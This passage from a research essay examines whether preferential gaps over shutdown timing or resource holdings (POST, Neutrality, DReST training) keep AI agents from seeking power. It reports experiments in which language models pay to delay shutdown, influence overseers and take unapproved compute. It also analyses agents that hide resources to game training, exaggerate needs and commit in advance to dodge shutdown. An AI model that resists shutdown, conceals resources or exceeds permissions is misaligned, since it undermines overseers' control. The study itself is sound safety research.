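Thornley's Evidence of Power case has the same structure, except that the agent expects to do better if it becomes rich by gathering resources than if it becomes rich by luck.

Developers could reduce the problem by giving the high class less weight. If it counts a ninth as much as the low class, keeping still scores about 3.6 and gathering about 2.8. This would probably harm users less than giving long lives less weight, because most agents have little need to plan for sudden wealth. But the agent would gather again once gathered resources were worth over 10 units more than unrequested ones, and early access to a large computing cluster could easily be worth that much.

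A wide class can also leave the agent with a reason to gather resources. An agent that keeps still and gets lucky might end up just over the limit, while one that gathers might end up with a hundred times as much. Both outcomes are in the high class, so the agent can prefer the one with more resources. Developers could use many narrow bands and also sort outcomes by when the resources arrive, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do with their schedules of contexts. The agent would then compare outcomes with similar resources at similar times, but it would have to consider some very unlikely situations, such as doing nothing and receiving a thousand servers within a few hours. Training would give little assurance that it judged these sensibly.

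### Standing orders

An agent can also bypass a resource gap by committing itself in advance, much as the agent in the coin-toss case bypassed its length gaps by building a robot. Suppose demand for the agent's work is equally likely to be strong or weak. With low holdings, the agent makes 3 units either way. With high holdings, it makes 12 units if demand is strong and 4 if it is weak. Gathering costs one unit, as before, and raises the chance of high holdings from 10% to 90%.

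If the agent already knows that demand is strong, it won't gather resources, because gathering would leave it one unit worse off in each class. But before it knows, it can place a standing order to buy more servers if demand turns out to be strong.

| Plan | Average output if peak holdings are low | Average output if peak holdings are high | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standing order | 3 | 8 | 11 |
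| Standing order | 2.9 | 10.3 | 13.2 |

The standing order helps because it makes strong demand more common among the outcomes where the agent has high holdings. The agent would place the order even if the high-holdings class counted only a ninth as much as the low-holdings class.

Businesses routinely use rules for buying more computing power when demand rises, so such a rule is much harder to recognize as a problem than a robot built to resist shutdown.

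### Why not use final holdings?

Sorting outcomes by what the agent holds at the end of its life would be simpler, but it wouldn't stop the agent from gathering a great deal, spending it all and ending with very little. Suppose the agent makes 3 units if it keeps still, whether it ends with little or with more because a gift arrives too late to use. If it gathers and spends, it makes 7 units, whether it spends everything or has some left over. Gathering is better both when the agent ends with little and when it ends with more, so Neutrality would require it to gather. Checking its holdings at any other fixed time has a similar flaw, because the agent can gather after the check.

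Peak holdings avoid this problem because spending money doesn't change how much the agent once had. But for the same reason, the gap doesn't stop an agent from regaining resources it once held. Suppose an agent borrows fifty servers for a job and then returns them. Its peak holdings can no longer fall below fifty servers, so acquiring fifty again doesn't change its class, and it can do so as freely as a maximiser would.

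Developers could instead sort outcomes by what the agent holds at every timestep. Getting the servers back would then change the outcome's class, but the agent would also become careless with money. Suppose it has $100 and can buy a tool for $20 or a slightly better one for $60. For any given record of later holdings, it does slightly better with the expensive tool. Buying that tool makes it likely to have $40 left instead of $80, but the agent ignores this shift between classes and spends the $60. If outcomes are sorted by peak holdings, the agent has a reason to save money for later use.

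### Unconcern about resources is not aversion to them

If the gap works as intended, the agent won't give anything up just to become richer, so it is unconcerned about how much it holds. An agent averse to holding resources would give something up to avoid them.

The difference matters when resources come as a by-product of the agent's best plan. Suppose an agent wants as many people as possible to read a book. It can put the book on a free website and reach 5 million readers, or sell it through an online shop and reach 5.1 million. The shop also pays royalties, which will almost certainly make the agent rich. If the shop reaches more readers whether or not the agent becomes rich, a neutral agent always uses it. The agent can then spend money it wasn't seeking on reaching more readers.

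The same kind of accident occurs in Thornley's Paperclip Factory, where the factory happens to cover the shutdown button. Such accidents should be rare, because resisting shutdown usually takes an agent away from its work. Gathering resources, however, is often part of the work. An agent that sells things earns money, one that manages a network needs passwords, and one that gives good advice gains influence. So the premise that gathering resources leaves an agent worse off within each class will fail much more often than the premise that resisting shutdown does.

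The gap also stops an agent from getting resources that people want it to have. The main example works the same way whatever the output is. If the agent analyses medical scans for a hospital, and gathering means renting a cluster with the hospital's permission, the neutral agent keeps still anyway, and the hospital loses three units on average.

An operator can avoid some of this loss by deciding how much the agent gets, since the agent will make good use of whatever it has. This might suit an assistant with a fixed budget. But the agent won't spend even a moment telling the operator that its budget is too small, unless developers give it some other reason to. If the agent ran a business, someone would have to anticipate everything it needed.

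Alternatively, developers could leave approved resources out of the count. The agent would then be free to gather them, but it would have a reason to get approval for as much as possible, perhaps by exaggerating its needs. Developers would also have to teach it what counts as approval. That depends on what people want, which is a kind of complexity that POST avoids.

Finally, the agent won't give anything up to keep its holdings small. Suppose a faulty setting will probably order a hundred servers instead of one. Fixing it would take a minute and slightly reduce the agent's output in both classes, so a neutral agent won't fix it.

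The agent also won't reliably return resources. Suppose it has borrowed ten servers for a job that is now finished, and it will make 1 more unit if it returns them and 4 more if it keeps them. Its peak holdings are the same either way, so it chooses the option that makes more units. It keeps the servers and will guard them as the agent in the last section guarded its tools. Sorting by holdings at every timestep would remove its reason to keep the servers, but it still wouldn't return them if doing so took any effort.

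### What counts as holding something

A log can show when the shutdown signal arrived, but determining how much an agent holds is much harder, even when it holds only money.

In many of Thornley's examples, the agent tries to increase its user's bank balance. If the account counts as the agent's, a higher balance can put an outcome in a different class, and the agent loses many of the preferences that were supposed to make it useful. If the account doesn't count, the agent can build up money there without limit and spend it as long as it has the password.

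A resource gap would also have to account for promises of future money and for copies of the agent. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill define an agent's wealth as its net worth plus the present value of its future payments. They also discuss how much copies of an AI system might care about money that goes to other copies. If a thousand copies each hold $999 and the limit is $1,000, each counts as having low holdings, although together they hold $999,000.

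Outcomes are even harder to classify by influence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concerns an AI system that affects the world by advising a person. Under the paper's definition, a good measure of the system's power must be zero when its messages have no effect, and must equal the power of an agent that acts directly when the person does everything the system advises. An adviser's power therefore depends on how far people would follow its advice, including advice it never gives. Developers would need to know this to tell which class an outcome belongs to.

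Sorting outcomes by power in general might avoid the need to list every kind of resource, but Tarsney points out that the ordinary concept of power is ambiguous. One natural meaning is the ability to bring about the outcomes one desires. Sorting by power in that sense would tend to separate outcomes in which the agent achieves a lot from outcomes in which it achieves little, so the agent would have few of the preferences that make it useful.

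An agent with a resource gap will still gather any resource that its developers leave out. If they count money and servers but forget favours, it has as much reason as any other agent to collect favours, and people who owe it favours may later lend it their servers.

### Making extra resources worth less

Thornley and MacAskill think it may well be better to create AIs that don't care about acquiring resources. But they also think training such AIs might be extremely difficult, partly because AIs will need to acquire resources to complete many of their training tasks. This is also a reason to doubt that developers could instil resource gaps. Thornley and MacAskill instead propose making each extra dollar worth less to the agent than the one before.

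They recommend a utility function of the form

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the agent's wealth and α sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Utility never reaches 1, however rich the agent becomes. If α is 0.01 per dollar, $394 already gives the agent 98% of the utility that any sum could give it. It would therefore rather have a 51% chance of being paid $394 than a 50% chance of taking over the universe.

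The risk of losing a modest payment can deter the agent that Thornley and MacAskill describe from a dangerous gamble, because that agent pays close attention to its odds of being rich or poor. An agent with a resource gap ignores those odds, so the same risk can't deter it. Thornley and MacAskill also don't need a sharp line between low and high holdings.

But their agent still prefers more resources to fewer, so it will take them when that is easy and safe. If it is too averse to risk, it will also prefer small, reliable thefts to honest work. They give the example of an agent that would rather have a 99% chance of stealing $10 than a 51% chance of earning $394.

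Even a utility function that levels off completely might not prevent gathering. Suppose the agent in the main example gets no benefit from output above some cap. A maximiser will then keep still only if the cap is between 2 and about 3.1 units. With low holdings it already makes 3 units by keeping still, so the cap has to be at or near a level it can reach without gathering. With a cap of 4, the agent averages 3.8 from gathering and 3.1 from keeping still, so it gathers.

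Experiments also suggest that risk aversion leaves the desire for resources largely intact. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four language models to behave as though they had been given a written description of a risk-averse character. The character would choose a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100, but a 75% chance of $600 over a guaranteed $5. The training made the models substantially more risk-averse, though it worked better on the two Gemma models than on the two Qwen models.

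On questionnaires about other attitudes, Dhoot and colleagues found that wealth-seeking barely changed and power-seeking changed only modestly. All four models became more inclined toward immediate rewards. If that carried over to their actions, it might discourage them from gathering resources for later use, but it would also discourage useful investments.

### Charging the agent for gaining power

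Another approach is to make gaining power a cost. The best-known version is *attainable utility preservation*, which Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer gives the agent a main reward and a list of other possible goals. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could pursue each of the other goals after taking it, and compares this with how well it could pursue them after doing nothing. The bigger the total difference, the bigger the penalty. In the notation of *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the agent's reward becomes

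R − λ × penalty / scale,

where R is the main reward, λ sets how much the penalty matters, and the scale is usually the size of what the agent could achieve by doing nothing.

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. If it applied only to losses, an agent could hide in a factory to avoid correction without being penalized, because hiding leaves it better able to pursue the other goals than being deactivated would.

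In the main example, a penalty worth more than 3 units would stop a maximiser from gathering. It would also make the agent averse to gathering, which a gap can't do. If the royalties in the book example carried a penalty worth more than 100,000 readers, the agent would use the free website. Developers wouldn't need a complete list of resources, because passwords and favours count as resources as long as the agent realises they would help with the other goals.

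But the size of the penalty matters in a way that the size of a gap doesn't. If high holdings added 5,000 units instead of 5, a penalty of 3 would make no difference. A penalty large enough to work would also stop the hospital's agent from renting its cluster. The penalty also covers losses of ability, so it discourages the agent from returning borrowed servers, since that would leave it with fewer options than doing nothing.

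An even stronger approach is to rank one aim above all others. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that an instruction to shut down should take absolute priority over an agent's task, so that no amount of success at the task could justify evading it. Developers could give the same priority to an instruction to return resources. This would deal with the borrowed servers, but it would not stop the agent from gathering resources before anyone gave the instruction. Giving absolute priority to holding little would be worse, because the agent would sacrifice its whole task to reduce its chance of becoming rich even slightly.

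Developers might want to combine one of these measures with a resource gap, but some combinations would have no effect. If the classes are narrow, all the outcomes in a class involve nearly the same holdings. A penalty that depends only on holdings, or a utility function that gives less value to extra wealth, therefore reduces the value of all these outcomes by nearly the same amount. Neither changes which option is better within the class, so neither changes what a neutral agent does.

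A penalty on the act of gathering would make a difference, because it applies to an agent that gathers and not to one that becomes rich by luck. The penalty could also be small for an agent with a resource gap. In the main example, such an agent needs no penalty to keep still, while a maximiser needs one of more than 3 units. In the book example, the agent with the gap needs a penalty that slightly outweighs the extra 100,000 readers it would reach through the shop. A maximiser would need a larger one, because it would also count the readers it could reach by spending the royalties.

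## Training agents to have the gaps

Developers would have to train agents to have either kind of gap, and the usual methods tend to produce preferences instead. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned more than usual. Suppose an agent can either collect a coin worth 2 in a short life, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect a coin worth 4 in a long life. The long life always earns more than the agent's average, so training keeps making the agent more likely to choose it, until it presses the button almost every time. By Thornley's behavioural definition, the agent then prefers the long life.

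Making the coins equally valuable wouldn't solve this. The agent would then have no reason to settle on one length, but it would also have no reason to keep choosing at random. Even if it did keep choosing at random, a slightly better coin in one life would end the randomness, so equal coins could produce indifference at most.

### Paying less for repeated lengths

In his earlier post, Thornley proposed training agents in the ordinary way, except that they get less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) turned this into a reward function, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*.

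The agent goes through the same situation many times. Each run is a *mini-episode*, and the whole series is a *meta-episode*. The agent can't see or remember which lengths it chose in earlier runs. In mini-episode number i, collecting a coin worth c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1, such as 0.9;
- a is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose the same length as this time;
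- k is the number of different lengths available;
- m is the most the agent could collect in a life of the length it has chosen.

If the agent had divided its earlier choices evenly, it would have chosen each length (i − 1)/k times. If it has chosen a length more often than that, the exponent is positive and the reward shrinks; if less often, the exponent is negative and the reward grows. Dividing by m cancels the advantage of the long life's better coin, because the maximum reward before the discount is then 1 at either length.

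With λ = 0.9 and the two coins above, an agent that always collects the best coin it can gets a reward of 1 in the first mini-episode, whichever length it chooses. In the second mini-episode, (i − 1)/k is 1/2. If the agent chose the long life first, choosing it again gives an exponent of 1 − 1/2 and a reward of 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, while choosing the short life gives an exponent of −1/2 and a reward of about 1.05. In the third, (i − 1)/k is 1. After two long lives, the reward is 0.9 for a third long life and about 1.11 for a short one. After one of each, the reward is 1 for either length.

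| Lengths chosen | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long, long, long | 1 | 0.949 | 0.900 | 2.849 |
| long, long, short | 1 | 0.949 | 1.111 | 3.060 |
| long, short, long | 1 | 1.054 | 1 | 3.054 |
| long, short, short | 1 | 1.054 | 1 | 3.054 |

An agent without memory has to use the same odds every time. It earns 2.849 if it always chooses the long life, and an average of 3.004, the mean of the four rows, if it flips a fair coin each time. Series that begin with a short life give the same rewards. The difference grows with the length of the series. An agent that chose the long life 32 times in a row would earn only about 0.2 in the last mini-episode.

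The table also shows why the agent mustn't remember its earlier choices. An agent with a memory could switch lengths after the first mini-episode and be certain of 3.054, which is higher than the coin-flipper's average. Developers would then have trained it to alternate between lengths instead of choosing at random.

The agent does best by collecting as much as it can, whichever length it chooses. In a long life, settling for the coin worth 2 would halve its reward. Thornley and colleagues prove that an agent that maximizes expected reward over two or more mini-episodes chooses each length equally often and performs as well as possible at each.

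### Two scores

To see how close real agents come to this ideal, the researchers use two scores. Let P(n) be the probability that the agent chooses a life of length n, C(n) the average value of the coins it collects in such a life, and M(n) the most it could collect there. Then, summing over all the available lengths:

- NEUTRALITY is minus the sum of P(n) × log₂ P(n).
- USEFULNESS is the sum of P(n) × C(n)/M(n).

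With two lengths, NEUTRALITY runs from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same length, to 1, for an agent that chooses each half the time. An agent can favor one length heavily and still score well above 0. One that chooses the same length 79% of the time scores about 0.75, and one that does so 89% of the time scores 0.5.

An agent has a USEFULNESS of 0.75 if it chooses short and long lives equally often, collects everything it can in short lives, and collects half of what it can in long ones. The score does not count what the agent misses by choosing a short life, which is the basis of Thorstad's objection about lost performance.

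Thornley and colleagues first tried DReST on very simple agents, each trained on a single small grid. In their main example, a run lasted four timesteps, or eight if the agent pressed the button. Agents with an ordinary reward function scored 0.20 on NEUTRALITY and 0.94 on USEFULNESS. The DReST agents scored 0.99 and 0.90, so they chose between short and long runs almost at random and performed only slightly worse.

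In a second experiment, they stopped dividing by m, since developers of more capable agents often won't know the most an agent could achieve. One coin was always worth 1, and they trained separate agents for many values of the other. With λ at 0.9, NEUTRALITY stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10. Developers therefore need only a rough estimate of m, and lowering λ would let them use an even rougher one.

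### Grids the agents had never seen

These first agents could have memorised what to do in one grid. Cullen and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, none of which was a rotated or mirrored copy of a training grid. They used two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, with 32 mini-episodes in each meta-episode.

| Algorithm and reward | NEUTRALITY on new grids | USEFULNESS on new grids |
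|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The agents with an ordinary reward settled on one length in every grid. The DReST agents still chose fairly randomly between lengths, even though the coins on offer differed from grid to grid. This suggests that they had learned something like a preferential gap, because indifferent agents would have chosen whichever length offered better coins.

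The averages leave some doubt about how complete the gap was. A NEUTRALITY of 0.75 could come from an agent that leans toward one length in every grid, or from one that is perfectly random in three-quarters of the grids and has a fixed choice in the rest. The second agent would have ordinary preferences about shutdown in a quarter of the situations it met.

USEFULNESS was 11% higher with DReST under PPO and 17% higher under A2C, which surprised the researchers. Agents trained with the ordinary reward did better on the training grids but worse on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely. The repeated mini-episodes didn't slow learning, since the DReST agents were ahead on new grids within the first tenth of training.

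### Language models

The evidence from language models has changed a good deal during 2026. In April, Cullen and colleagues reported training the small model Llama-3.2-3B on written descriptions of a grid with a list of possible actions. Across 1,000 new descriptions, the model chose the best short life 564 times and the best long life 436 times, and never chose an inferior option.

They then gave the DReST model 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer, raising its expected reward but reducing human oversight. It did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model with ordinary training. Because there were only two options, a model that had merely become more random would do so at about the same rate as the DReST model.

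A later version of the paper tested whether Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B would accept a lower score to influence when shutdown happened. Qwen's mean probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30, while Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. But in October the researchers announced that the order of the options had partly caused some of their earlier language-model results. A model that always picks the first option will seem to choose at random between short and long lives if the order varies.

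They therefore repeated the experiments with four other models, shuffled the options, and had the models reason briefly before answering. The 2,048 training prompts each described a task, such as analysing a dataset for an economist, with a result graded from 0 to 10. The model chose when it would shut down and whether to deliver the stronger or weaker work. The test prompts had the same format but came from six kinds of task that the models hadn't trained on.

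| Model | NEUTRALITY before training | After ordinary training | After DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.231 | 0.031 | 0.798 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.759 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.118 | 0.058 | 0.648 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.079 | 0.036 | 0.880 |

These scores understate how random the models' choices were. The researchers estimated them from eight answers to each prompt, and even a perfectly random model would average only about 0.90, because eight coin flips seldom split evenly. The randomness also remained when they compared only answers to prompts with the options in the same order. USEFULNESS was at least 0.99 in every DReST model, so the models nearly always delivered the stronger work.

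POST therefore seems fairly easy to instil, at least when a prompt spells out the lengths and the scores. But for shutdown, it matters whether a model with these gaps also satisfies Neutrality. The researchers tested this with 500 prompts of a kind not used in training. In one, the model is summarising a legal case and can spend time on a script that makes an early shutdown less likely.

| Choice | Score after early shutdown | Score after late shutdown | Chance of late shutdown | Expected score |
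|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't write the script | 3 | 9 | 0.35 | 5.1 |
| Write the script | 1 | 7 | 0.75 | 5.5 |

A model that maximises its expected score will write the script, but a neutral model never will, because the script lowers its score by two points at either length.

After DReST, Qwen3-14B took the action that delayed shutdown in 67.7% of its answers, compared with 80.5% before training and 87.0% after ordinary training. The rate was lower after DReST than after ordinary training by about 20 percentage points in Granite, 19 in gpt-oss and Qwen, and only 5 in Gemma. Neutrality requires a rate of zero, but the means in the earlier version were 0.30 and 0.23, and the October results are higher still.

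The researchers noticed that DReST made the most difference when delaying shutdown brought little benefit, so they wrote 300 more prompts in which delaying shutdown raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. On these prompts, DReST lowered the rate by 17 to 27 percentage points relative to ordinary training, to 44.6% in Qwen and 48.3% in Granite.

This is better evidence that DReST does more than add noise, since noise alone would push rates toward 50%, not below it. But it also shows that the odds still affected the models' choices. A neutral model would give up nothing to change the odds, whether the benefit was large or small. These models behave more like maximisers that give the odds of each length less weight than before. If so, they should again become more willing to give something up for a longer life when more depends on living longer, as it would for an agent with a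 large stock of resources to use.

The results are also a problem for the argument from POST to Neutrality. Thornley expects competent agents that lack a preference between two lives not to pay to change the odds between them. Gemma's choices between lives of different lengths were highly random, yet it was nearly as willing to pay as before. More competent models than these small ones may refuse to pay, but developers would be relying on a connection that has so far been weak. They could instead train Neutrality directly, using choices between lotteries, as Thornley allows.

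In control tests, the DReST models changed the odds of shutdown in only 3% to 8% of answers when doing so would lower both the expected score and the score at each length. They almost never accepted a lower score to bring shutdown forward. When an action delayed shutdown and improved the score at one length or more without lowering it at the other, they took it in 95% to 100% of answers.

### What coins can't show about resources

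The last of those controls is the most relevant to resource gathering. It has the same structure as a choice about whether to take a computer that would improve an agent's work and, as a side effect, make the agent harder to switch off. Neutrality requires the agent to take the computer. The DReST models took opportunities with this structure almost every time, although the prompts weren't designed to test resource gathering.

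The DReST agents were at least as good at collecting coins in new grids, but this is limited evidence about whether agents with preferential gaps gather resources. DReST rewards agents for collecting as many coins as they can at each length, and the coins are their goal, not a means to it.

The button that delays shutdown is the only thing in the grids that is useful to an agent purely as a means. Agents with the ordinary reward learned to press it whenever a longer life offered more coins, while DReST agents learned to press it only some of the time. DReST agents therefore did less for the sake of survival, but the grids contain no equivalent of a tool that makes an agent more productive without giving it more time.

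Suppose that in a long life the agent can reach either a coin worth 2 or, if it first fetches a key, a coin worth 6. Its reward before the discount is 6/6 = 1 with the key and 2/6, or about 0.33, without it. DReST would therefore give the agent three times as much reward for fetching the key. An ordinary reward function would also train it to fetch the key.

No published experiment seems to measure how much agents gather resources as a means to other goals before and after they are trained to have length gaps. *Instrumental Choices* comes close to the right kind of measurement, because some of its tasks let an agent take credits or computing quota that belong to others, but its models were not trained to have length gaps.

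### Is length easier to train than holdings?

Thornley argues for training POST partly by comparing it with training an agent to share human goals. Developers who try to train human goals may reward the wrong behaviour because they can't tell what the agent has done. Even if they reward the right behaviour, the agent may learn some other goal that earned the same reward. Thornley claims that his method largely avoids both problems, because developers can easily observe when an agent's run ended and so reward its choice of length accurately, and because a simple condition like POST is more likely to carry over to new situations.

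The first half of this looks right, because a log can record the time of shutdown without anyone judging whether the agent was honest or helpful. The evidence for the second half is mixed. The models' randomness carried over to new tasks in a familiar format, but their refusal to pay carried over only partly. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that making POST robust might be as hard as making agents share human goals. They plan to compare how well POST and other conditions carry over, which is the comparison needed to test Thornley's claim.

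The prompts also made length unusually easy for the *models* to observe, by stating when shutdown would happen under every option. An agent working on a real system would have to notice for itself that, say, moving a job to another server will delay its shutdown. The researchers suggest that AI companies could add clear ways of affecting length to their existing training environments, such as requesting more time or spending resources to stay on. Agents would then learn that these actions affect length, but may or may not apply the lesson to other actions.

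Developers could use the same reward function for resource gaps by counting repeated levels of holdings instead of repeated lengths. This would probably work about as well in a written prompt, since "finish with ten servers" is no harder to read than "shut down after 50,000 timesteps", and a model that can learn to choose randomly between lengths can presumably learn to choose randomly between levels of holdings. More realistic training would raise the following difficulties, which are not from a published source.

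The most serious problem is that an agent could exploit any mistake in measuring what it holds. Suppose it can make 3 units of output with low holdings and 7 with high holdings. Dividing each by the most it could make at that level gives 1 in both cases, as intended. But if the agent gathers resources and hides them, developers will count its holdings as low and divide its 7 units by 3. It then earns 2.33 before the discount. An agent that will be counted as having low holdings earns most by secretly having high ones, so the training would teach it to conceal resources. Even a reliable count would depend on a good definition of holdings, which is hard to give. If the developers' own computers end each run, an agent can't exploit a mistake about the run's length in the same way.

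DReST also rewards an agent for choosing each option about equally often. An agent with length gaps has to delay its shutdown in about half of its mini-episodes, which is harmless in a grid. If developers sorted holdings into ten bands, the agent would have to end up in each band about a tenth of the time. On a task that needs only the lowest band, the agent would spend about nine-tenths of its training acquiring more than it needed, and would presumably get good at acquiring the excess.

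Developers would also have to estimate the most an agent could achieve with each level of resources. The experiment with unequal coins suggests that they could be wrong by a factor of ten and still get a fair amount of randomness. But access to a large computing cluster might raise an agent's output a hundredfold, and developers might not know this in advance. They could lower λ to compensate, but they would have to know roughly by how much.

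Finally, an agent's ordinary training seldom rewards it for choosing when to shut down, so that training does little to counteract DReST. Thornley and MacAskill worry that AIs will need to acquire resources to complete many of their training tasks. If so, ordinary training would strongly counteract a resource gap. An agent might learn to choose randomly between different amounts of resources in the special mini-episodes and keep acquiring as much as possible everywhere else.

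### How to test for resource gathering

Researchers could use existing methods to test how length gaps affect resource gathering. They would train two copies of one model on the same prompts, one with DReST over lengths and the other with an ordinary reward. Without the second copy, they couldn't tell whether a change came from the gaps or from more training.

A first stage that takes little compute would use written choices like the one about the legal case, with an added option to acquire a second server. The numbers can come from the earlier two-timestep choice between working and gathering. Researchers can vary d, the extra output from the server, separately from the server's effect on shutdown.

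| Extra output d | Chance of early shutdown after gathering | Ordinary maximiser | Neutral+ agent with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | gathers | works |
| 1 | 0.5 | works | works |
| 1 | 0.9 | works | works |
| 3 | 0.1 | gathers | gathers |
| 3 | 0.5 | gathers | gathers |
| 3 | 0.9 | works | gathers |

Length gaps should reduce gathering in the first row, have no effect in the middle four, and increase it in the last. The increase is the most useful prediction because few other explanations would account for it. A model that had become generally timid would gather less in every row, and one that had become more random would move toward 50% in every row.

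To test resource gaps, researchers would need another version of the model and a choice like the earlier one between gathering and keeping still, in which the model might get rich even if it keeps still. If shutdown comes at the same time either way, a model with length gaps should gather, while one with resource gaps should keep still.

The second stage would use tasks like those in *Instrumental Choices*, because written choices don't show what an agent will do when nobody has set out the options. In one task, an agent has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and can take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, it has to submit a training job before a deadline, and can use an account it wasn't assigned, which has a larger computing quota. A program checks the final state of the system to see whether the agent took the shortcut, so the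 result doesn't depend on what the agent says about its reasons.

The benchmark already separates useful resources from useless ones. When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it 7.6 percentage points more often if it helped with the task than if it didn't. Researchers could add a version in which the extra credits don't help with the task but delay the agent's own shutdown. Taking the credits would have to use up some working time, because Neutrality doesn't forbid an agent from delaying shutdown when it gives up nothing to do so. Length gaps should then make agents take fewer of the credits that only delay shutdown, without changing how many they take of the credits that only help with the task. It would also help to record whether the agent takes any credits, how many it takes, and whether it resists when an operator tries to take them back.

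Such a test would need many runs, because agents seldom take these shortcuts. Across ten models, agents took them in 5.1% of 1,680 runs, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), showing that training had halved a 5% rate would take about 900 runs of each version of a model. The benchmark used 168 runs per model. When the researchers blocked the honest way of finishing the task, the rate rose to about 18%, and detecting a halving of that rate would take about 230 runs of each version. Runs of the same task tend to have similar results, so the test would need more runs than these estimates.

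Researchers would also have to check whether training had produced the gaps in these same models. The current DReST models still pay to delay shutdown in a large share of their answers. If such a model kept taking credits that were useful only for delaying shutdown, the training might simply have failed. Taking credits that help with the task wouldn't suggest this, because even a perfectly neutral model is predicted to take them.

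## Whether an agent would keep its gaps

An agent that has preferential gaps after training may later lose them. It might fill them itself, because gaps can make it miss things it wants, or further training for another purpose might gradually remove them. The idea that capable agents will complete their own preferences goes back to Omohundro and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. If this is right, the most capable agents would be the least likely to keep their gaps.

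### Trading down

The usual argument relies on *money pumps*. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes these as situations in which an otherwise rational agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. The simplest example is an agent with circular preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will pay a little to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, which leaves it with C again but less money.

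An agent with a preferential gap can end up with something it likes less than what it started with. Suppose you are holding mint ice cream with chocolate chips, and you have a gap between pistachio and either kind of mint. Someone offers to swap your ice cream for pistachio, and then to swap the pistachio for plain mint. If you choose at random each time, you have a one in four chance of making both swaps and ending up with plain mint, which you like less. Over ten such encounters, the chance of this happening at least once is about 94%. An agent with length gaps could similarly swap a long life with four paperclips for a short life with one, and then swap that for a long life with three.

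You didn't have to make either swap, so this pump allows the loss but doesn't force it. Gustafsson adds a principle of precaution to get a pump that does. Roughly, an agent should avoid a situation in which it might choose something worse and couldn't gain anything better. One reply is that the agent could enter the situation and not make the bad choice. But Gustafsson has also written a behavioural version of the argument, and behaviour is what matters for Thornley's agents. If an agent chooses at random at both steps, it loses the chips a quarter of the time, whether or not its choices are rational.

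In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley points out that AI safety researchers use money pumps to predict what advanced agents will be like, while others use them to support a claim about what rationality requires. Both conclusions need substantive assumptions, so neither is a theorem. He thinks a crucial assumption in the argument for completeness is probably false.

### Filling a gap by committing in advance

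Another argument is that an agent with preferential gaps misses out on gains. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth made it with David Lorell in a post called *Why Not Subagents?* and restates it in *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. Wentworth takes a lack of preference to mean that the agent won't give up either option to get the other. Such an agent never swaps its mint with chips for pistachio, so the first pump can't start. But if it is holding plain mint, it also refuses pistachio, which it could then have swapped for mint with chips. To get the chips, it would have to commit to both swaps.

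Wentworth applies this to a shutdown button. Suppose an agent can end up with a poor result and the button unpressed, a good result and the button unpressed, or the button pressed. It prefers the good result to the poor one, but has a preferential gap between each of these and the button being pressed. It could commit to getting the button pressed in some cases where the result would otherwise be poor, and to preventing the press in an equal number of other cases where the result would then be good.

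| Outcome | Before committing | After committing |
|---|---|---|
| Unpressed, poor result | 30% | 10% |
| Unpressed, good result | 20% | 40% |
| Pressed | 50% | 50% |

The button is as likely to be pressed as before, and the agent does better when it isn't pressed. But the agent now accepts a pressed button to avoid a poor result, and gives up a pressed button to get a good one. It acts as if it ranked a pressed button between the poor result and the good one, so it has filled its gap.

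In the discussion beneath Wentworth's post, a reader asked why this would be bad if the overall chance of a press stays the same. The answer was that people want to choose *when* to press the button. The agent presses it in some cases where people would have left it alone, and stops them from pressing it in others where they want to.

The AI alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen gives a version aimed directly at Thornley's proposal. An agent has a 90% chance of being lucky, and it first learns whether it was. It can then shut itself down or carry on, and by default it chooses at random. Carrying on is worth more if it was lucky.

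| Outcome | Default | With a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky, long life | 45% | 50% |
| Unlucky, long life | 5% | 0% |
| Short life | 50% | 50% |

The agent gets the right-hand column by committing to shut down whenever it is unlucky, and four times in nine when it is lucky. The odds of each length of life stay the same and its long lives improve, so under Neutrality the agent prefers the commitment if it gives up nothing to make it. Gillen concludes that an agent following Thornley's rule would complete its preferences if someone offered it the chance and it could also adjust the probabilities of its own future choices.

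One reply is that an agent needn't assign probabilities to its own future choices. Gillen answers that these choices are events in the world like any others, and this seems right for an agent that can look at records of what it did before. A better reply is that the commitment takes resources. Gillen's case is a form of managing the news, like the case of the robot that resists shutdown after a good coin toss, and Thornley gives this reply to both. But the need for resources only makes such commitments less common, and its effect depends on how many resources the agent needs to bind itself.

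### Sticking to a plan

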